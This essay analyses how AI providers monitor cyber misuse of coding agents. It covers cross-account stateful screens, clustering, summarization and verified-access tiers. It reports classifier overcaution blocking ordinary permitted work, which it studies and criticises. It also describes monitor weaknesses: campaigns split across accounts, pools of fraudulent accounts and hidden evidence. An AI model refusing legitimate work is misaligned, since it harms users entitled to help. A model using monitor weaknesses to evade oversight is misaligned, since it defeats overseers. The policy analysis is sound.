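A language model reads across accounts only at this point. It receives the current request and the most suspicious entries from the cluster, and allows or refuses the request. It is instructed to treat related offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties. As in the two-stage screen, the compute-intensive model reads only a small share of the traffic.

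The decision applies only to the current request. By the time the third hospital account triggers a review, the agent has already listed the services and checked the login page. This kind of screen can stop a campaign before it finishes, but the provider still has to deal with the earlier accounts.

### What the tests found

Brown and colleagues tested the screen on attacks they had divided among accounts so that each session looked harmless. They mixed these into a much larger stream of benign records from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test with fresh benign samples. The ordinary screen used for comparison ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference in results should come from the memory. They counted a campaign as caught if the screen refused any harmful request in it. The false positive rate was the share of benign conversations in which the screen refused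 something.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Screen | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85% | 4.30% |

With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, memory let the screen catch about 11 more of every 100 campaigns at the same false positive rate. At 85% recall, it halved the false positives. One attack stream of 272 harmful conversations came with 27,200 benign ones. At these rates, the screen would interrupt about 1,170 of those benign conversations with memory and about 2,450 without it.

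The stateful screen also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. On a measure of the slowest detections, it needed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary screen that caught fewer campaigns. That still lets a campaign run for a long time, although the researchers found that the screen flagged misuse before the most harmful stages. The screen added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, and the rest had to wait for the model that reads activity across accounts.

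These results probably overstate the screen's performance in some respects. The traffic was simulated, and the attack tasks came from security benchmarks, largely capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. All the pieces of one puzzle concern the same small problem, so they are likely to have similar vectors. A real intrusion moves from scanning to passwords to databases. The three hospital requests have the same target but little overlap in topic, so they might well end up in three different clusters.

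The researchers also treated the puzzles as forbidden work, but only to have something to measure. Many people solve such puzzles to learn about security. If forty students on a course try the same exercise one evening, each from their own account, a screen of this design will find a coherent offensive workflow across the accounts. The test's labels would count that as a correct detection, even though the students were only doing a course exercise.

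Brown and colleagues report that the stateful screen's advantage over an ordinary screen narrows as benign traffic grows. A stateful screen's error rates, unlike an ordinary screen's, depend on how many people use the service, because each extra user may add a slightly suspicious entry to some cluster. At a provider with a million conversations a day, benign conversations would outnumber those in a 272-conversation campaign by nearly 3,700 to one, a much higher ratio than any in the test. The provider could lower the ratio by giving the stateful screen only traffic that a first classifier has marked as security work. If that were 1% of the total, the ratio would fall to about 37 to one. But the classifier might not mark sorting patient records as security work, and the stateful screen would then miss that part of the campaign.

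The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the screen for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The screen also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but activity within the same conversation stopped making a difference after the first few thousand tokens. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions, which may explain part of this pattern. Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

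### Searching past traffic

A provider can also look for campaigns after the fact. That is too late to stop the requests, but investigators can compare far more activity at once and take time over it.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name for connecting activity across sessions and accounts. A model extracts attributes, such as the topic, from each conversation in a large sample. The system converts these short descriptions into vectors and groups them into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. An analyst can then browse thousands of clusters on a map without reading the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a daily run on a million would cost about $490 a day at that rate.

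To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with few conversations or users when researchers use it to study how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. That threshold would exclude a campaign of thirty sessions. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns the filter off and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

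In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude.

Both were bulk operations that repeated the same activity, which is the kind of pattern clustering by topic finds best. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it may miss harm spread subtly over several requests. A careful intrusion into one company could be both rare and varied, so Clio is probably better at revealing the resale networks that attackers buy access from than the attacks themselves.

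*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a different method, developed at Anthropic, that follows one user closely. A model first reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the user's overall activity that cites typical interactions. The model also rates how harmful the activity looks, and people review the worst cases by checking the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

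The researchers built this method to monitor Claude's use of a computer's screen and mouse, where a single click could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using it to look for harmful cyber use. It should suit the inventory project well, because one user built the tool over three sessions and the summaries would put the password check next to the file of addresses. Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, but a summary that meets that standard may still leave out an address or file name that would have connected two sessions. The method also wouldn't connect the three hospital accounts unless something else had already linked them.

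### Risk scores, reviews and bans

Providers consider more history when they make decisions about an account than when they decide on a single request. OpenAI judges cyber risk by whole operations and campaigns, so its plans for Astra cover harmful work spread across accounts and products, and attackers who take over verified users' accounts.

An account that crosses thresholds in OpenAI's monitoring may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human review. The reviewers consider the account's behaviour as a whole. OpenAI may act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

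Some of these measures change how the screen treats the next session. OpenAI trained Astra with a second refusal boundary, under which it refuses most of the dual-use work allowed under the standard one. OpenAI uses a boundary of this kind to apply stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts. Whether Astra agrees to prove that a flaw is exploitable could therefore depend on the account. Reserving the wider monitoring context for the few high-risk accounts also takes much less computation than reading long histories for everyone.

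This approach is weak against new accounts, which have no history. The clearest evidence of how many accounts a determined group can obtain comes from a different kind of abuse, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which companies secretly used Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic attributes the largest such operation to Alibaba and says it used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. With a pool that size, an attacker who needs a few hundred sessions could use a separate account for each, so no account would build up a risk score.

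Anthropic now tries to attribute such accounts to one organisation, using metadata and signs of irregular activity, and to act against them together. Waiting until the whole group is known makes it harder for the operators to carry on elsewhere, but it lets the activity continue in the meantime. A few more days of copying outputs does limited damage, but a victim of an intrusion may lose its data in that time. Anthropic did not wait with GTG-1002, which seems the better choice when the targets are real companies.

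Attackers' working habits can also link accounts, since groups like GTG-10007 reuse the same files across sessions. An unusual target list that appears in sessions from two accounts is much stronger evidence of a common operator than two requests on a similar topic. Such a match would also link the scanning, password and database stages of an intrusion, which topic clusters may separate.

Several people can also use one account. In Anthropic's report, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group of data thieves and extortionists, used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50029's software rotated among its stolen keys. A risk score for an account with a stolen key mixes the victim's work with the attacker's, and banning the account would harm the victim a second time. Replacing the key would stop the attacker while letting the victim keep using the account.

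Many companies also build products on a provider's model, so thousands of people may reach it through a single account. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to their requests to show which end user sent each one. OpenAI can then restrict that user instead of the whole product. If a company leaves out the identifier, one customer's activity could interrupt service for all its customers.

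### Linking the wrong people

Any method that connects accounts will sometimes connect unrelated people. On the day a severe vulnerability becomes public, thousands of defenders ask how it works and whether their systems are exposed. Their requests are similar, recent and somewhat suspicious, which is what the stateful screen looks for. Brown and colleagues found that in early versions, ambiguous examples stayed too long in a cluster's memory and caused many false positives. The final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries. Brown and colleagues still acknowledge in that model's instructions that the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work and may itself cause harm.

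Shared software can mislead a provider too. Anthropic notes that anyone can download offensive agent frameworks such as PentAGI, so two accounts may send nearly identical instructions only because their users installed the same program. A shared network or payment card is also weak evidence, because colleagues use the same office network and family members may pay with the same card. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that in early November OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. Days later, users complained of widespread account closures. Those affected included resellers, people with seats on team plans, and some who said nobody else had used their accounts. OpenAI had not explained the closures, so any connection with the new limit is a guess.

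The more accounts investigators link to an attacker, the more likely they are to include an innocent user. Suppose they link 20 accounts to a known attacker, and each link independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one such group in three would include at least one innocent user. If the investigators then use those accounts to find more, a wrong link can also bring in an innocent person's colleagues.

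Acting on a whole organisation can do a lot of damage if the decision is wrong. In April 2026, a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts without an explanation and could appeal only through an online form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The suspension was apparently a false positive, probably by an automated system. It may have had nothing to do with linking, but wrongly linking a company's accounts to an attacker would have the same result.

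A mistake about a single account can also last for days. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) describes a security researcher who had been using OpenAI's service to take apart the software of his own television. OpenAI closed his account in October for "Cyber Abuse", then restored it eleven days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. He had a public following, and well-known people had taken up the argument. Most users in his position would lack those advantages.

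The available figures don't show how common such mistakes are. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones. These cover every kind of violation, including fraud and use from unsupported countries. About 3% of appeals succeeded, overturning roughly 0.1% of all bans. The true error rate could be much higher, because many people never appeal and a reviewer may repeat the original mistake. But errors could also be rare among the bans that weren't appealed, since operators of throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of bans without telling them what the first reviewer decided, and by reporting cyber cases separately.

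An appeal is particularly hard to win when the evidence comes from other people's sessions. A user can't explain why strangers made requests similar to hers, and the provider can't show her their conversations. A provider should therefore require more evidence to ban an account than to review it more closely. A similar topic or a shared network could justify reading an account's sessions together. A ban should require something more specific, such as the same stolen credentials appearing in two accounts, and a person should check that evidence. Anthropic took this approach with Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) and took no automatic action based on clusters alone. The stateful screen goes further, since it can automatically refuse a request partly because of what other people have done. If it instead sent borderline cases to a reviewer, and refused automatically only when the current session itself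 contained harmful steps, it would catch some campaigns later but block fewer people just because their activity resembled someone else's.

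## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Attacks are almost certainly a tiny share of what coding agents do, so most of the people a provider stops will be innocent, whether it refuses doubtful requests automatically or passes them to a reviewer. The number of people it stops depends on the threshold, the score above which the screen flags a session.

### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical provider handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its screen has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The screen catches 80 of the malicious sessions but also flags about 20,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only one flag in 251 is correct.

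If *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

(*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is as small as one in 10,000, better recall hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. If the screen caught all 100 attacks, still only one flag in 201 would be correct, whereas halving the false positive rate instead would make one in 126 correct.

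Suppose a slower model then rereads every flagged session and keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 76 attacks and 400 innocent sessions, so about one flag in six is right. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 79 hours a day, or full-time work for ten people. One in six would be a good rate for security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' networks. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of these teams' AI-related alerts, or about one in 17, are genuine risks.

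The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so that an innocent session flagged by the classifier is no more likely than any other to mislead the slower model. This is unlikely, because both stages examine the same steps. A penetration tester's session, for example, contains the steps of an attack and could mislead both. If the slower model keeps 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, the reviewers get 4,000 innocent sessions along with the 76 attacks. One flag in 54 is then right, and the reviews take about 680 hours a day. The dependence may help a little with detecting attacks, because the classifier probably catches the more obvious ones, and the slower model may keep more than 95% of those.

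The figure of 100 attacks is also invented, and no provider has published a real one. If there were ten attacks a day, only one flag in 54 would be correct, even if the two stages were independent.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, knowing that this blocks some that are probably benign. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin. The margin covers a large share of low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some work that the company classes as benign.

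The margin allows for scoring errors, so a harmful request that scores somewhat too low is still above the threshold. Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only a narrow piece of behaviour, which is usually harmless when the margin is wide. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this sense.

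Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch, partly because the model was more capable, so a missed attack could do more harm, and partly to avoid delaying the release. At launch, the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It initially blocked almost all biology queries, and according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules in more detail, retrained it, and reduced the number of biology requests that switched to a weaker model by about 85%. Much of the original margin therefore seems to have made up for an unfinished classifier, rather than reflecting a settled view of how much caution biology needs.

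The cyber margin grew at first and shrank later. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had concluded that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so security alone did not justify the extra false alarms. But the US government had imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic needed to restore users' access to the model. After the relaunch, it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints that the filters were blocking many software development tasks.

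Anthropic has reduced false alarms twice since then. To test Fable 5.1 in September, it sampled real cyber-related traffic and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. For Fable 5.2 in November, Pogorelec reports that early testing showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

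A provider can reduce blocks by raising the threshold, which lowers recall, or by improving the classifier, which doesn't have to. The number of blocks doesn't show which the provider did. There is some evidence that Fable 5.1's classifier improved, because it flagged practically every harmful example in Anthropic's own test while blocking less defensive work. However, a test can't reveal a small loss of recall if the screen catches every harmful example in it.

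### What over-blocking looks like

Many of the documented false alarms date from April 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with stricter cyber safeguards. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer records or shares changes to code. The classifier blocked the request. It also blocked a user of Cursor, another company's coding tool that offers Anthropic's models, who was building a work scheduler for a factory assembly line. Cursor replied in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* that it only passes on Anthropic's decisions and can't change them. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the same forum, lists changing a setting from true to false among the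 edits that failed.

Complaints multiplied again when Fable 5 came out in June. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher on IBM's X-Force security team, said it rejected even a request to read a blog post, according to *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026). In the same article, security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report about a session that switched models after the user typed "hello!". Another user could not get help editing the CV of an application security architect.

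Such blocks can also delay people responding to an attack. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reported in August that safety filters had begun to obstruct investigations of real incidents, and that Claude had refused to read another agent's code. Anthropic's own rule classes incident response as benign, so this was a classifier error rather than a disagreement about policy.

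Complaints show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. SC Media counts more than 30 reports of wrongful blocks filed on Claude Code's public bug tracker in April 2026. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) compares this with two or three a month in mid-2025. Claude Code probably gained many users in that time, and most people who are blocked never file a report.

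The few measured rates differ widely. At launch, Anthropic reported a rate of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model switch or refuse on 8 to 9% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. The security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 security-relevant coding tasks and saw no blocks. This result counts against Suiche's impression that the filter reacts to keywords, at least for people writing or repairing code. It is only weak evidence about how the filter treats people who need to show that an attack works.

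A rate per session can also mislead, as cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A chat may involve a handful of model calls, while an agent can make hundreds, and each is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the screen wrongly flags one benign call in 2,000, independently each time. A chat with five calls then has a 0.25% chance of being interrupted, but an agent session with 300 calls has a 14% chance. To wrongly flag only 2% of such agent sessions, as in the hypothetical example, the screen could wrongly flag only about one benign call in 15,000.

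Switching models lowers quality somewhat, even when the work continues. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that roughly 15% of tasks were diverted. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of switching. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, cites a better comparison from Anthropic, in which the same model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Fable 5.1's safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones of Mythos 5.1.

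### When a long session stops midway

A false alarm does the most damage late in a session. Whatever triggered the classifier stays in the record, so the classifier can block later requests too. yurukusa lists cases in which even the message "ok" failed after a first block, and one in which a command triggered the classifier by printing a 17,000-line blocklist. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Other researchers had to restart their sessions from scratch.

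The code survives because it is on the user's machine, but the user loses the agent's record of which approaches had failed, which files it had changed and what it planned to do next. The computing charge for rebuilding that record is fairly small. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, so sending 200,000 tokens again costs $2, but the user may also need an hour to work out what state the project is in.

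Automatic switching has made this problem less severe for Fable's users, since the session normally continues with Opus 4.8. Switching doesn't help if the weaker model's safeguards block the same record.

### Explaining a block and appealing it

The message Helton received gave a broad reason for the block, "violative cyber content", but not the specific trigger. It included links to the usage policy and an application for verified access, and suggestions to edit the last message, start a new session or try an older model. In a short chat the user can guess the trigger, but in a session with hundreds of steps it could be any file, search result or command output that the agent has read.

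AI companies have sometimes intervened without telling users. When OpenAI began rerouting flagged GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a less capable model, only a test version of the Codex command-line program notified users. OpenAI promised in *Cyber Safety* to add the same messages to its other programs within days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards, though these targeted the development of frontier AI models rather than cyber use. After protests, it apologised and made them visible.

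In a statement reproduced in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic defended hidden safeguards. It argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It warned that making them visible would temporarily increase false alarms. The same reasoning applies to cyber screens, since a detailed explanation helps an attacker as well as an engineer. A reasonable compromise would be to name the category and the item that triggered the block, such as one file, without giving the score. That would save an honest user a lot of guessing and probably tell an attacker little.

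Appealing a single block mostly improves the classifier for later users. Anthropic asks people to report blocks through the feedback command in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in its apps or, for API requests, an appeal form. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), reports from a similar command in OpenAI's Codex are used to tune the classifier. Customers Anthropic has approved for security work get something closer to a real appeal. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one such customer, offers an escalation form and promises that a team will review the specific block.

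Neither that email nor Anthropic's help page on blocked Fable requests gives a response time. Helton resolved the problem by applying for verified access, which took a few days, although yurukusa claims that the programme often rejects individual developers automatically. Providers can act fairly fast on a fault that affects many people at once. Vaughan (2026) reports that a Codex release in July 2026 caused so many false positives that OpenAI rolled it back within four days. But even a few days is too slow for an engineer who has to patch an exposed server within hours. She needs a remedy in the product itself, either a weaker model that still works or a second check that takes seconds. Providers could show how well appeals work by publishing their median response time and the share of blocks they overturn.

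### Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

In the hypothetical example, the classifier alone wrongly flags 250 sessions for each attack it catches, and the two stages together wrongly flag about five. Suppose a false alarm costs $50, for half an hour of an engineer's time. Blocking every session the classifier flags is then worthwhile only if each attack stopped would have done more than $12,500 of damage. If the provider blocks only the sessions that the slower model also flags, the break-even damage falls to about $260. Only the damage that the block prevents should count. If the attacker can finish the job the next day with an open-weight model, the block prevents much less than the victim's total loss.

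These averages can understate how many false alarms come with each additional attack caught, because the last few attacks are the hardest to tell from legitimate work. In the tests of the stateful screen, raising recall from 65.8% to 85% also raised the false positive rate from 1.47% to 4.30%. At those rates, the hypothetical provider would catch 19 more attacks a day and wrongly flag about 28,000 more sessions. That is nearly 1,500 false alarms for each additional attack, compared with about 220 for each one it was already catching.

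The right threshold comes from the same comparison of harm and benefit that decides whether to forbid a kind of work, applied to one session. If a false alarm costs *F* and a correct block prevents damage *D*, blocking is worthwhile when the chance that the session is an attack exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *D*)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds for different activities can be:

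| Activity | Cost of a false alarm | Damage a correct block prevents | Block when the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public addresses | $50 | $100 | 33% |
| Writing an exploit for a known flaw | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Encrypting files across a network and deleting the backups | $50 | $1,000,000 | 0.005% |

Blocking a scan prevents little harm, since the attacker can run Nmap by hand. Blocking an exploit prevents more, but blocking one by mistake may leave a defender's patch untested. With a single threshold of 1%, the provider would block a scan that had a 2% chance of being part of an attack, and 98 of every 100 people it stopped would be honest. It would also allow a session that had a 0.5% chance of ending in ransomware, accepting an expected loss of $5,000 to avoid a $50 interruption.

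The harm from a false alarm also depends on circumstances. A half-hour delay matters far more to a hospital trying to remove an intruder than to a student. A provider can't rely on a user's word alone that there is an emergency, but it can reduce *F* for everybody by choosing a milder response. Holding one command for a few seconds does so little harm that it is justified at a much lower probability of attack than ending the session is.

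To use such thresholds, a provider has to know how likely an attack is at a given score. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of an attack, and the odds at that score can vary widely between kinds of work. Google's probe, for example, wrongly flagged benign security requests nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so a false positive rate averaged over all users would have hidden most of the burden on security staff. To estimate how likely an attack is when exploit writing scores 0.8, the provider needs people to review a random sample of exploit-writing sessions with scores near 0.8.

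## Giving security researchers verified access

An exploit-writing session that scores 0.8 is much more likely to be an attack if the account is a day old than if it belongs to a security tester whose employer the provider has checked. The main answer to dual use is therefore to judge the user as well as the request. Under verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for users whose identity and security work it has verified.

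An identity check can let attackers through and turn defenders away. Suppose 100 attackers and 9,900 defenders want help writing exploits, and the check rejects 95% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders. Five attackers and 7,920 defenders pass. If, as before, helping one attacker does 500 times as much harm as helping one defender does good, the harm cancels the benefit of helping 2,500 of the 7,920 defenders, so the provider should help those who pass. But the check also shuts out 1,980 defenders. These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often its check makes either mistake.

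### How OpenAI's programme changed

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less and to reverse-engineer compiled software. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promises objective criteria and increasingly automated checks because it doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

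By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a tool to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a tool to run the exploit against a live website. At first, only organisations and people who defend critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

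Defenders were still running into refusals that summer, at OpenAI and elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue removed the outer screen from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for people who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them.

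OpenAI interrupted this gradual loosening with Astra. When it released Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI would widen access through Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". At the end of November, most Blue users still had Astra with its standard safeguards. According to OpenAI's help pages, the exceptions were Blue users in organisations also approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself.

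The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. The strongest general model an individual could use with fewer refusals was GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra that OpenAI rates below its "Critical" threshold.

### The two programmes compared

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was initially free and offered a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models, while Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic argued that a wider release would require safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had built. On 6 October, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. It also acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models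 "block most cyber work".

This is how Anthropic and OpenAI described their tiers around the start of December 2026:

| | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic Specialized | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations; up to 75 users | Organisations that test vital infrastructure; up to 25 users | Adults and organisations | Businesses only |
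| Proof required | Photo ID or business registration; description of the work | Also evidence of a testing team, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the Red Team tier blocks | Identity check, or a business check and suitability review | Business check and separate approval |
| Security conditions | Login with a second factor; API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection | For individuals, a hardware security key | Single sign-on; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
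| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploits, offensive tools | Testing power grids or bank transfer systems; the most severe techniques | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |
| Work still barred | Offensive testing, plus the bans that apply to every tier | Infrastructure testing, plus the same bans | The bans that apply to every tier | Most advanced attack work; unauthorised targets | Unauthorised targets; some higher-risk work |
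| Decision time | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently running late | No target | No fixed time | No fixed time |

Anthropic gives independent researchers its strongest model but limits the kind of work they can do with it, whereas OpenAI limits both the work and the model. Anthropic's arrangement is clearly better for someone analysing malware, but it relies more on Anthropic's ability to keep a very capable model within the tier's limits.

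Neither company promises approved users uninterrupted work. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block tasks that a tier allows. OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on a switch before making a request. These steps keep a customer's other software from running with looser safeguards by accident, but they don't stop a dishonest user from turning on the switch.

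The waiting times matter most to organisations that have not planned ahead. A company that discovers an intruder on Monday could get Anthropic's lowest tier of access by Wednesday if Anthropic meets its review target, but permission to reproduce the attack may not come until the incident is over. Anthropic gives qualified applicants the lower tier while it considers them for a higher one, which helps with the first few days of an investigation.

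### What Daybreak Blue makes possible

The system card for Astra has the best evidence that verification makes a practical difference. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for red-teaming tasks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI also reports that the rate rose to 100% for tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

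GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar pattern, rising from 5% to 90% on exploits and from 8% to 66% on red teaming. Since Blue changes the safeguards rather than the model's skill, these gaps show how much work the safeguards were blocking. An unverified engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is serious will hardly ever get Astra to complete the work.

Blue still leaves many requests blocked. On another test, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests. The system card calls these "arbitrary cyber requests", which makes the figure sound worse for defenders than it is, because the test consists of advanced scenarios such as chaining several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining administrator access, according to the August announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them normally and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue makes almost no difference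 for this kind of work, and access depends almost entirely on approval for Red.

OpenAI designed these tests to check that safeguards don't hinder defenders, so they provide little evidence about the danger. Someone who takes over a Blue account can presumably create exploits as easily as its owner can. The launch figures for Astra also describe a configuration that most Blue users still didn't have in November. To judge the trade-off, outsiders would need to know how many verified accounts OpenAI later caught being used in an attack, compared with unverified accounts that attempted similar work.

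### Who is left out

A bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws to software makers, may need to combine two minor flaws to convince a company that together they are serious. Combining them is exploit development, which Anthropic allows only for organisations with Red Team Access. OpenAI refuses nearly all such requests in its Blue tier. Neither company has a regular way for individuals, however skilled, to apply for this help.

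An independent researcher could register a business, but a small testing firm must also meet demanding requirements to join Anthropic's Red Team tier. It can qualify with an accreditation, membership of an international body for incident response teams, or a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A firm with none of these must be at least a year old, publish information about its services, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply evidence of a recent job. One-person firms and new firms can't meet all of those conditions, so a CVE credit is their most realistic way to qualify.

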